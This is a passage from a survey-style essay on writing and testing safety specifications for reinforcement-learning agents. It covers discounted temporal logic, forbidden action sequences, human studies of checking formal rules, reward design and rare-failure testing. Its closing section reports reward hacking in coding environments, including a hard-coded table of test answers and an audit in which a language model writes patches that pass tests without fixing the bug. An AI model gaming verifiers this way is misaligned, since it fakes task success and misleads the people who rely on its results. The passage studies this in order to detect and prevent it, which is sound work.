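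A user who knows only the smallest transition probability can calculate an upper limit on T, but Perez and colleagues' formula gives about 18 million steps for the same three-state room. A user who underestimates T loses the guarantee without warning.

The last option is to change the meaning of operators such as "always" and "eventually". *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) does this with a discount rate λ below 1. If the first collision happens at step n, "always avoid cars" has a value of 1 − λⁿ instead of 0. If the player first reaches the exit at step n, "eventually reach the exit" has a value of λⁿ instead of 1. The paper proves that such rules are PAC-learnable, but if the operators have different discount rates, the best policy may need unlimited memory.

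Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a more general condition. An objective is learnable if, for every ε, there is some number of steps after which further events can change its value by at most ε. This covers ordinary discounted rewards and several earlier variants of LTL. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

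The main objection to discounting is that it changes the rule. Perez and colleagues note that the discounted versions differ significantly in meaning. The discounted rule mostly penalizes being hit soon, so with λ = 0.99, a player who is certain to be hit at step 1,000 scores 0.99996 on "always avoid cars", almost as much as one who is never hit.

### The time limit as part of the rule

Discounting works because it effectively imposes a time limit. With λ = 0.99, nothing after step 459 can change the value of "always avoid cars" by more than 0.01. A designer who wants a guarantee without special knowledge of the environment has to give the distant future little or no weight, either by discounting it gradually or by cutting it off at a fixed step.

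The time limit makes the rule learnable by ignoring dangers too rare to matter within that limit. Suppose the rule in the two-button room is "do not fall through the trapdoor for 100 steps" and p is one in a million. An agent that always presses the wrong button still satisfies the rule 99.99% of the time. That counts as nearly perfect, so the algorithm no longer has to find out which button is which. Over a million steps, the same agent has a 63% chance of falling.

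Whoever chooses the limit therefore decides which dangers the specification covers. Whether the limit belongs to the rule or to the environment also matters a good deal to a designer, although Yang and colleagues call the difference only conceptual, and mathematically they are right. If the rule reads "always avoid cars" and the limit sits in a wrapper around the simulator, a colleague who shortens episodes to save computation also weakens the safety specification, probably without noticing. Writing "for 100 steps" into the rule makes the change visible.

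### Forbidden sequences of actions

Some rules can hold forever without any of these difficulties because they concern only what the agent has just done. Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, wrote constraints as regular expressions, which are patterns for sequences of symbols. These can express every rule that LTLf can and some that LTLf can't, such as requiring a trace to have an even number of steps.

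The "dithering" rule forbids moving left, right, left, right, or the reverse. Another rule, against "overactuation", forbids four moves in a row in the same direction. A translation function turns each step of the game into a symbol, and an automaton reads the symbols and recognises forbidden sequences. The agent also observes the automaton's state, so it can tell how close it is to a violation. The automaton resets with each episode, so it misses a forbidden sequence that spans two episodes.

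Quint and colleagues either subtracted a penalty for each violation or blocked the action that would complete a forbidden sequence, in which case the agent took its next-best choice. These are their results for the Atari game Breakout, including a rule that the paddle must stay near the ball:

| Rule | Violations per 100 steps: no constraint | Penalty | Blocking | Score: no constraint | Penalty | Blocking |
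|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overactuation | 13.59 | 0.45 | 0 | 272 | 297 | 302 |
| No dithering | 0.12 | 0.0008 | 0 | 272 | 264 | 295 |
| Paddle near ball | 13.40 | 6.15 | 0 | 272 | 315 | 218 |

With blocking, no violations occurred in any of the Atari tests. Strictly enforcing a rule that kept the paddle near the ball, which is a human strategy, lowered the score. In Space Invaders, the agent had no recorded violations of a rule about keeping away from bullets even without a constraint, so the lack of violations with blocking is not evidence that blocking works.

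Agents trained with blocking did not always learn to avoid the forbidden actions on their own. When Quint and colleagues removed the block after training in Space Invaders, the agent overactuated 14.62 times per 100 steps, compared with 10.88 for an agent trained without a constraint.

They also tried the automaton in 12 Safety Gym environments, where it tracked the distance to the nearest hazard and training used a Lagrangian penalty. Agents that observed its state accumulated less cost over training in 11 of the 12. Quint and colleagues report that these agents did better overall in six environments, which matches their figures for return and accumulated cost. If violations are counted at the end of training instead, the agents had both higher return and fewer violations in only four.

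Like other shields that look only a short way ahead, blocking is reliable only if the agent always has a permitted action left. The agent always had one under all the rules that Quint and colleagues enforced this way, but it would sometimes have none under a rule against touching cars.

Even a short pattern is easy to get wrong. Quint and colleagues write the dithering rule as .\*(ℓr)²|(rℓ)², where ℓ and r are moves left and right, .\* stands for any earlier moves and the vertical bar means "or". By the usual conventions, .\* applies only to the part before the bar, so the expression forbids left-right-left-right at any time, but right-left-right-left only as the first four moves of an episode. Brackets around the two alternatives would fix this, as in their expression for overactuation, .\*(ℓ⁴ ∪ r⁴).

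## People checking formal rules for capture the flag

A person who reads a rule before training starts might catch a mistake such as the missing brackets in Quint and colleagues' dithering rule. Researchers often recommend temporal logic partly because people can read it. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can check such rules. They showed 62 adults a position in a game of capture the flag and a formal specification of how the robots may move, and asked whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. The participants answered correctly 45% of the time.

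### A rule that allows a losing plan

The experiment used signal temporal logic (STL), which has the "always" and "eventually" operators of LTL but gives each a first and last step. STL formulas can also include comparisons between numbers, such as a robot's coordinates. For example, F[0,30](x = 1) means that the robot is in column 1 at some step from 0 to 30.

An invented example shows why such rules are hard to check. On a grid of seven by seven cells, a blue robot starts in column 1, row 4, and the whole of column 1 is its home. The flag is in column 6, row 4. A red player stands still between them, in column 4, row 4. At each step the robot moves one cell up, down, left or right, or waits. It wins if it fetches the flag and brings it home by step 30 without entering the red player's cell. The designer writes this specification, in which ∧ means "and":

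F[0,30](x = 6 ∧ y = 4) ∧ F[0,30](x = 1) ∧ G[0,30] ¬(x = 4 ∧ y = 4)

In words, the robot reaches the flag at some point, is at home at some point, and never enters the red player's cell. The following trace satisfies the specification:

| Step | Column, row | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 4 | The robot is at home, which already satisfies the condition about home |
| 1 | 1, 5 | It leaves the red player's row |
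| 2 to 6 | 2, 5 to 6, 5 | It passes the red player |
| 7 | 6, 4 | It reaches the flag |
| 8 to 30 | 6, 4 | It waits beside the flag |

The robot meets all three conditions but loses because it never takes the flag home. The designer relied on the unstated constraint that the robot comes home after fetching the flag. Anyone who knows the game is likely to read that order into the formula.

Requiring the robot to be at home at some point between steps 15 and 30 doesn't help, since it could wait at home until step 15, reach the flag at step 22 and stay there. The specification works if the robot has to reach the flag by step 15 and be at home at some point from step 16 to step 30. If the designer requires the robot to reach the flag by step 6, no plan can satisfy the specification, because the direct five-step route runs through the red player's cell and the shortest detour takes seven steps.

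A person can prove a specification invalid by finding one losing plan, but to confirm that it is valid, they have to rule out losing plans among up to 5³⁰ (about 900 billion billion) sequences of actions.

### Thirty questions each

Siu and colleagues recruited most participants from a pool of volunteers from the general public. They also emailed research groups in formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to specify and verify systems, but left out their own groups. Participants earned more for correct answers. Before the test, they learned the game's rules and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback.

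Each participant then judged 30 cases, drawn at random from 60. The robots had to avoid the red players, who never moved, and bring a flag home. There were three possible answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale.

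The specifications contained 17 to 49 symbols, nested two to four levels deep. They came in three formats: the raw formula; an English translation of the symbols, with each condition on its own line and nested parts indented; and a decision tree. Some programs that learn specifications from data produce decision trees.

Siu and colleagues expected four things to make people more accurate and more confident. The results for accuracy were mostly disappointing:

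| Expected to help | Result for accuracy |
|---|---|
| Familiarity with formal methods | Helped, but only weakly (rank correlation 0.28) |
| More education | Significant in the main analysis, but not as a simple correlation |
| English text or a tree instead of a formula | No significant effect |
| Shorter, less nested specifications | No significant effect, though errors rose slightly with complexity |

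Participants averaged 13.6 correct answers out of 30, with a standard deviation of 6.1. Random guessing would have produced about 10 correct answers, but answering "valid" every time would have averaged 15, because half of the specifications were valid.

The participants leaned towards answering "valid". They gave that answer more often than not, both when the specification was valid and when it allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In a safety check, wrongly approving a specification is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved rule permits the harm.

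Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to make confidence a useful guide to accuracy. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Participants preferred the English text to the other formats, although it did not improve their answers.

### One trace or every trace

Researchers who call formal specifications interpretable usually mean that every symbol has a definite meaning and the specification is short enough to read. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic is interpretable. Three cited social science research to support this, and none tested the claim on anyone but the authors.

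People do misread the symbols. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their work after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL in a research talk and nobody in the audience pointed it out. They asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, repeated this with other groups and added questions on LTLf, the version for finite traces. The questions varied between surveys, so only large differences between rows mean much:

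| Group | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |
| 40 students on a course about LTLf, 2023 and 2024 | 16% | 21% to 25% |
| 24 researchers, mostly from an LTLf symposium, 2023 | 20% | 34% |

Writing was harder than reading for every group, including the experts, although the symposium's participants had little time. In the earlier surveys, the most common writing error was leaving out an "always", which made a rule apply only at the start or at one moment. When reading, half of the 2021 students and nine of the eleven in 2022 forgot that "a until b" requires b to happen eventually.

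A typical task in the later surveys was to write "red is on exactly once" as a formula. Fourteen people wrote a formula equivalent to F(red ∧ X G ¬red), where X means "at the next step". This formula requires red to be on at some step and off at every later step, but it allows red to have been on any number of times before. As in the capture-the-flag example, the people who wrote it were probably picturing a trace where nothing had gone wrong earlier.

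Misread symbols can't fully explain the poor results in capture the flag, because people did no better with the English text, which had no symbols. The number of traces a person has to consider seems to matter more. The researchers from the symposium were wrong only 8% of the time when they judged whether a single trace satisfied a formula. The claim that people can interpret formal specifications is therefore reasonable if it means that they can check one recorded run against a rule, but there is little evidence that they can foresee everything the rule allows.

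### Making people draw the plans

If people approve a rule too quickly, making them work through examples might slow them down. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried this with 55 adults and a simpler game. The robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps and stay more than one space away from the red players. The specifications were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols, and used words such as "always" and "eventually" in place of logical symbols. Participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

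Some participants had to draw plans before judging whether a specification was valid, while a control group answered without drawing any. To call a specification valid, they had to draw three plans that satisfied it and won the game, but one plan that satisfied it and lost was enough to call it invalid. In one of the groups that drew plans, a program rejected any plan that broke the specification.

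The two drawing groups took about twice as long as the control group. They were right 66% and 67% of the time, compared with 62% for the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. In both this experiment and the earlier one, people did only 12 to 15 percentage points better than random guessing. Overall accuracy was 65% here and 45% in the earlier experiment, but this experiment had two possible answers, so guessing alone would give 50%.

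Without the program's feedback, 34% of the plans that people drew broke the specification. But people who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn plans that satisfied it than people who correctly rejected it. Three winning plans are easy to find for many faulty specifications, including the capture-the-flag example, so finding them doesn't show that a specification is valid.

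One participant, who had a better method, "imagined my robot was 'suicidal'" and looked first for any way it could get caught, then for any way it could miss the goal. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing whether people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, do better than experts in logic.

### Experts writing rewards

A designer could put the requirements into the reward instead of writing them in logic. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning do this for a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can't eat while thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The experts only had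 to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Of the experts, 53% chose reward values for which the best policy was not the one they wanted. Most of the rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but many failed when they were in opposite ones. One expert reasoned that quenching thirst mattered more than eating and set the reward for being hungry but not thirsty at 0.3. The best policy was then to stay at the water and drink forever, because the agent collected 0.3 on most steps without a risky trip to the food.

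Booth and colleagues trace such errors to a habit they observed in 83% of the experts, who ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match. This ignores how often the agent will be in each situation, which determines the return. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes checking a reward by instead asking a person to compare whole patterns of behaviour and measuring how closely the reward matches those comparisons.

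The experts also seemed to fit their rewards too closely to one learning program. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier dropped a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting. But their test did not use the experts' own algorithms and settings, so some of the 15 may have just picked a worse reward.

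Their computer experiments with 5,196 rewards for the same task give clearer evidence. When they changed the discount rate from 0.99 to 0.8, the ranking of the rewards changed almost completely (rank correlation 0.07). Whether a reward works may therefore depend on a setting that a reviewer never sees. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that only one of ten publications on self-driving cars fully described its reward, discount rate, termination conditions and step length.

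### Reasons for caution

The capture-the-flag experiment had only 13 participants who knew formal methods well, too few to show much about how experts differ from one another. All the participants were new to the task and had a single session to learn it. Experts rarely check a specification by eye, since they normally have software for this. Neither the experts nor the participants from the public faced any penalty for approving a dangerous rule.

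The task was also artificial because its rules for winning were exact. Siu and colleagues could not have marked the answers otherwise, but a computer can check a specification against exact rules without human help. Designers need human reviewers when nobody has written down what counts as success. Hurley and colleagues argue that this difference makes the results more worrying, because people who can't check a rule against a simple, explicit aim will probably do worse with a vague one. But a reviewer who has worked with a robot for years may know where it tends to go wrong, which no participant could have known.

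### Tools that explain specifications

Several later tools show people examples instead of formulas. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a debugger that draws signals satisfying an STL formula, so that the formula's author can notice where it differs from what they intended. The tool's developers found it useful even though they knew the logic well. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used a simple interface to build LTLf queries and watched matching clips of an agent. They mostly understood what they saw, which fits the finding that people are good at judging single traces. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a tutor that drills learners on the errors from the surveys.

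People can also demonstrate what they want and have a program infer the formal rules. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), participants tended to disagree that the formal rules they had written matched what they meant. The rules inferred from their demonstrations were more reliable.

Language models can write specifications too. In *PAT-Agent* (2025), people using a language-model tool built significantly more accurate formal models than a control group. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 programmers rated a language model's program specifications about as easy to understand as the reference versions. These ratings are weak evidence of understanding, though, because people's confidence had little to do with their accuracy in capture the flag.

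A model that explains a specification may have the same bias as the people reading it. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven language-model tutors on 10,836 pairs of solutions and feedback in propositional logic, which has no operators for time. The tutors were nearly perfect on the best solution steps, but they too often accepted incorrect steps and rejected correct but roundabout ones.

A fluent English translation would probably not have helped the capture the flag participants much, since they already had one. Hurley and colleagues propose that software search for edge cases and show them to the reviewer. For the specification with the flag in column 6, a single trace showing the robot waiting beside the flag until time runs out would be enough.

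## Testing for rare violations, and testing the rule itself

A person who can't foresee everything a rule allows can still run the agent and label what it does. Giacobbe and colleagues followed every trace for their Atari agents, but when the game or the agent acts partly at random, the tester can't do this and has to rely on a sample. A sample with no violations is weak evidence about rare ones, and no evidence at all if nothing the agent could do would break the rule.

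### Thirty clean runs

If an agent violates a rule in a share p of its episodes, the probability of seeing no violation in N independent random episodes is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest violation rate that a clean sample leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

After 30 runs without a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate, p, is about 9.5%. An agent that breaks the rule at that rate would still pass the test one time in twenty. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000 at the same confidence level, the tester needs 2,995 clean runs. When the number of runs, N, is large, the limit is close to 3/N, so supporting a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many runs.

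The calculation assumes that the tester samples starting conditions as often as they will occur in use and fixes the number of runs beforehand. A test that allows one violation needs about 4,740 runs instead of 2,995. Retraining until an agent passes also weakens the result. If twenty agents each violate the rule in 1 episode in 1,000, on average one of them will complete 2,995 runs without a violation. The result holds only for episodes of the tested length.

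Some uses require far lower rates. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a carmaker for which one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The carmaker would need about 300 million miles without an accident to show with 95% confidence that its car is worth selling.

### Predicting where an agent will fail

Uesato and colleagues tried to find failures in fewer runs by choosing the starting conditions. They used two simulators. In one, an agent drives a car round a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, a humanoid robot starts in a random standing posture and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres.

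The researchers trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition. The network needs examples of failure, but a good agent rarely fails. After about 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid fell only once in 110,000 episodes. They therefore trained the network on records from the agent's training, when weaker versions of it failed more often. Their program then draws 1,000 random tracks (or 10,000 postures), runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

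| Median over five agents | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Average episodes to the first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Average episodes to the first failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in episodes | 198 times | 3,100 times |

The saving in time is smaller because the predictor also needs training. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall, compared with 6 minutes of searching after 70 minutes of training. A simpler alternative, repeating the starting postures that had caused falls during training, took a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a fall. But one agent had learned to cope with all of those postures and still fell from others.

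A failure search gives the designer an example to study. If it finds nothing, the tester can't apply the formula for clean runs, because the starting conditions were not random. The predictor also relies on the finished agent failing in much the same situations as its weaker versions, so it may miss a weakness that appeared late in training.

### Estimating a rate from a biased sample

Uesato and colleagues also used the predictor to estimate how often an agent fails. The tester draws more of the risky starting conditions than would normally occur, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. This method, called importance sampling, estimates the failure rate as

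(1/n) · Σ wᵢcᵢ, with wᵢ = P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise, P(xᵢ) is the normal probability of its starting condition, and Q(xᵢ) is the probability with which the tester draws it.

Suppose 1% of tracks have a hairpin bend, and the car crashes on 10% of those and nowhere else. Its true failure rate is 0.1%. A tester who draws hairpin tracks half the time gives each crash a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. In 1,000 runs the car will crash about 50 times, which gives an estimated failure rate of 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%. Random testing would produce about one crash, too few for a reliable estimate.

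In the experiments, the tester wanted an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of tests. For the car, this took 750 runs with the predictor and 11,000 without it. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 runs with the predictor and 510,000 without it. The method also helped the tester choose among 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training. After random testing, 36 of them had never failed, so the tester could not rank those 36. With the predictor, the tester picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing chose. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so the version picked with the predictor was not the last one.

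Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, as long as every starting condition that can lead to a failure could be selected. A single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the car also crashes on a tenth of tracks with an S-bend, which make up another 1% of tracks, but the predictor rates S-bends so safe that the tester draws one only once in 10,000 runs. In 99 out of 100 tests of 1,000 runs each, the car never crashes on an S-bend, and the tester reports about half the true rate. In the remaining test, a single crash with a weight of 100 raises the estimate to about 10%.

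A common precaution is to draw a fixed share of the starting conditions from their ordinary distribution. If that share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to bound, with high confidence, the probability of failure over a whole set of starting states. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies a similar mixture to a Go2 robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 simulated runs. At that rate, 50 random runs would contain no failure 98% of the time.

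Choosing the starting condition doesn't help if the danger comes from an unlucky choice by the agent, which may act at random. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter the model's weights to make the rare event more likely, then correct for the change. They tested this on more than 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion.

### Starting from the edge of danger

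Some dangers lie far into an episode, where an agent under test may seldom arrive. Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, therefore tested agents from the middle of a level of Super Mario Bros.:

1. A search program tries out actions from the start of the level. Each time Mario dies, it goes back and tries something else, until it has found a route to the end.
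2. The program marks the "boundary states" on this route, where it had to turn back from a wrong choice.
3. The tester replays the route up to a boundary state and hands control to the agent.
4. The agent plays for 40 steps, and the test fails if Mario dies. The tester repeats each test ten times, because the outcome varies.

Deaths during the search confirm that the rule against dying can be broken, and the rest of the route shows that a safe way forward existed. In a random environment, the program has to repeat each action to see its possible outcomes. By the same calculation as for clean runs, it needs 22 tries for a 90% chance of seeing an outcome with a probability of 10%.

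Every agent failed some of the tests. An agent that could only run and jump to the right failed about 10% of them, and the agent with the most actions to choose from failed about 38%. Tests that started slightly before or after the boundary states revealed violations at two places where the agent had passed the test that started at the boundary state itself.

The search selects dangerous situations that the agent might never reach by itself, so a failure rate of 38% is not the chance of dying in ordinary play. Tappler and colleagues argue that a safe agent should cope with any situation it faces. This standard makes sense for a robot that someone might push off course, but it is stricter than necessary for a game character that always starts in the same place. The tests also cover only one route, so they miss dangers elsewhere in the level.

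### Is guided search worth the trouble?

A tester without a predictor can start from common sense about what makes a task hard. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, test the hardest starting conditions first, such as a lunar lander that begins with a violent push, and spread the remaining tests evenly. Their four agents failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random runs. In a pole-balancing task, the method needed 63 tests on average to find the first failure, while random testing needed 492. For a walking humanoid, the averages were 525 and 1,261. All four more elaborate methods did worse than random testing in pole-balancing. Some of them use the reward to guide their search, and the reward is the same for every successful run.

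Random testing also did well in a larger comparison. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared it with five guided methods, with 12 hours for each method in three environments. On a two-legged walker, random testing found 8,026 distinct failures, more than four of the guided methods did, and the fifth found 11,945. In a driving simulator with far more possible starting conditions, three guided methods beat random testing. The methods found failures from almost entirely different starting conditions, so a tester who uses only one will miss most of what the others would find.

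Kang and colleagues counted a failure only if a second, more reliable agent succeeded from the same start. This keeps impossible tasks from counting against the agent, but it also discards any failure the two agents share. Training an agent on the failures that testing finds can also make it fail more often. After Kang and colleagues did this with one method's failures, random testing found 48% more failures than before.

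### Rules that nothing can break

All these methods take the rule as given. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise this requirement: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One of them wrote

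F[0,30]((v > 100) ⇒ G[0,20](v > 100))

where ⇒ means "if … then". A parked car satisfies this formula, because an "if" with a false condition counts as true. So does every other car. If the speed is ever 100 or less in the first 30 seconds, the formula is true at that moment, and if it never is, the car stays above 100 for the first 20 seconds. Replacing ⇒ with "and" would fix the mistake.

Dokhanchi and colleagues' software detects such formulas before anyone runs a test. It checks whether a formula is always true or always false, whether one condition follows from the others, and whether part of the formula makes no difference. It can also find recorded traces that satisfy a rule only because its condition never arose. For example, any trace without an alarm satisfies the rule "whenever the alarm sounds, the guard later goes to the gate", even if the guard never goes there. *Robust Vacuity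 for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an estimate by Beer and colleagues that about 20% of specifications pass this way when engineers first verify a new hardware design, and their claim that such passes always point to a real problem.

A tester can't tell from a rule's logic alone whether the environment makes violations impossible. In Cliff Walking, a rule against standing on the cliff cells is logically sound, but the player never occupies those cells. The tester therefore has to confirm that some policy breaks the rule, for example by training an agent with a reward of 1 for every violation. If the agent succeeds, the labelling function can detect at least one kind of violation. If it doesn't, the rule may be empty, the environment may be safe, or the agent may have failed to find a violation that is possible.

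A deliberately bad agent should also break the rule in as small a way as possible. Even with its missing brackets, Quint and colleagues' rule against dithering catches an agent that moves left and right all game. To expose the error, the agent has to wait one step, move right, left, right and left, and then stop, which the designer meant to forbid but the rule allows.

Testing with bad agents covers only the mistakes that someone has imagined. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) repaired their checks on software agents until the checks rejected all 209 defects in a test set. The repaired checks then accepted 23.3% of defects of a new kind.

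### No reward for trivial specifications

The same problem arises when a language model writes the specification. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write specifications for existing programs. A verifier can prove that a program meets its specification, but every program meets the specification "true".

One way to check a specification is to test whether it rejects wrong outputs. Consider a program that should return the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The tests pair the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] with the wrong answers 14, 100 and 3, and an empty list with the wrong answer 99. A specification that only requires the answer for a non-empty list to be at least as large as every element rejects one of these four cases. If it also requires the answer to be in the list, it rejects three.

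The reward has four parts: 0.05 for readable code, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if the verifier accepts it, and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects. Under these rules alone, a trivial specification would score 0.50, while a serious attempt that failed verification would score 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero reward to trivial specifications and to any answer that changes the program or adds unproved assumptions.

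They did not measure the effect of the zero-reward rule separately, but they removed other parts of the reward in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Without the wrong outputs in the reward, the share of wrong outputs that the model's specifications rejected fell from 22% to 19%. Without the verification reward, this share rose to 29%, but fewer specifications passed the verifier than before reinforcement learning began. A rule that rejects everything would get a perfect score on wrong outputs, so the tester also needs correct behaviour that the rule must accept.

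Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a specification can reject every wrong output in the test set and still be incomplete. Their method also treats the program as correct, so an accurate specification of a faulty program includes the fault. When the specification comes first and the model writes the program, a weak specification is easy to exploit. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), one task required only that the answer not be negative, and a program that always returned the same number earned the reward.

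A designer of games or robots can apply the same idea by changing a winning trace into a losing one, for example by having the capture-the-flag robot wait beside the flag, and checking that the specification rejects the losing trace.

### Agents that stand still and episodes that end early

An agent that never does anything risky will have no violations, even under a sound rule. Testers can check for this by running an agent that does nothing. If it passes, as it would under all three rules for the robot in the varnished room, they should report safety together with task performance. In Tappler and colleagues' tests, the safest agent after 20,000 episodes of training also had the lowest reward, but after 80,000 episodes the safest agent had the highest.

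It also helps to count how often the agent faced the danger. Suppose a robot completes 2,995 runs without a fall but passes the stairwell in only 30 of them. The runs support an overall fall rate below 1 in 1,000, but the rate could still be as high as 9.5% in runs where the robot passes the stairwell. The second figure is the relevant one if the designer later moves the door closer to the stairs.

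To check whether episodes end too soon, the tester can lengthen them and record the step of each first violation. If new violations keep appearing after the old limit, that limit was too short to catch them. Kang and colleagues, for instance, counted a fall by the two-legged walker only if it happened within 300 steps. Tappler and colleagues advise making a test considerably longer than the shortest path to an unsafe state. The tester also needs to record how long each trace lasted, since raising the limit has no effect on an agent that dies early.

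### Showing borderline traces to people

None of these checks shows whether a rule forbids the right things. The designer needs people to judge that, and people judge single traces much better than whole formulas. The most useful traces are those that barely pass or barely fail. A tester can find them by editing a trace one action at a time until the verdict changes, or by starting from boundary states like those in Super Mario Bros.

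For the bell rule, one such trace might show the robot ringing the bell and leaving ninety steps later, and another might show it leaving one step before it rings. The tester should ask people whether the robot behaved acceptably, without telling them whether each trace satisfies the rule. If people object to the first trace, the rule needs a limit on the delay. If they disagree, the designer has to decide what the rule is for before changing the formula. Their answers apply only to the traces they saw, and a person watching a recording may miss a violation that isn't visible, such as a motor overheating.

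## Coding environments for language models

Reinforcement learning is now central to training language models, and in programming tasks the reward usually depends on whether the model's work passes a set of tests. A model can therefore earn reward without doing the task, as the boat scored points without finishing the race.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes its training as a Markov decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete response. The reward usually comes only at the end of the episode. A coding agent also runs commands, edits files and reads the results.

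### The description, the sandbox and the verifier

SWE-bench, a widely used collection of programming tasks, takes bug reports from 12 open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the model receives the report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to write a patch (a set of code changes). The tests used to check the patch include some that failed before the repair and should now pass, and others that passed before and should still pass.

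The safety specification for such a task is spread over three places. The description states what the user wants. The sandbox, an isolated computer in which the model works, determines what the model can do. The verifier, here the tests and the program that runs them, determines what earns reward. The tests may not check everything in the description, and may require something it leaves out.

Most verifiers look only at the end result, whereas the labelling functions for Atari games checked every state. They also leave out much of what a programmer would take for granted:

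- Leave the tests and the scoring program alone.
- Solve the general problem, not just the tested cases.
- Work out the answer instead of looking it up.
- Don't fake the thing that the verifier checks for.

The second of these is the hardest to enforce. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines a task in which a program was supposed to rewrite database queries. A model passed with a table of answers to the 16 queries in the tests. Every answer was right, so no single test result could have revealed the problem.

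Answers can also leak into the task itself. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built an environment for diagnosing failed training runs. In an early version, a simple keyword-matching rule got a perfect score of 1.000 because the prompts contained hints about the answers. After they removed the hints, the same rule scored 0.296. Testing an environment with a program too simple to do the task serves the same purpose as running an agent that does nothing in a gridworld.

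### Wrong patches that pass

Rajan wanted to know how many tasks reward a wrong solution. The main audit covers 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that software engineers had already screened for quality. It has three steps:

1. An attacker, the language model Claude Sonnet 4, sees the bug report, the tests and the start of the reference patch, which is the repair that the project's programmers made. It writes up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the problem.
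2. The tests run on the patches that the attacker is fairly confident about.
3. A second model writes a program that tries 6 to 12 inputs on each passing patch and on the reference patch.

A task counts as hackable if a passing patch behaves differently from the reference on at least one input. The attacker passed the tests on 14 tasks, but on three of them it had only found the correct repair. That leaves 11 hackable tasks, or 22.4%. A stronger attacker found many more:

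| Attacker | Tasks where a passing patch differs from the reference | Tasks where it differs on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 57.8% | 21.8% |
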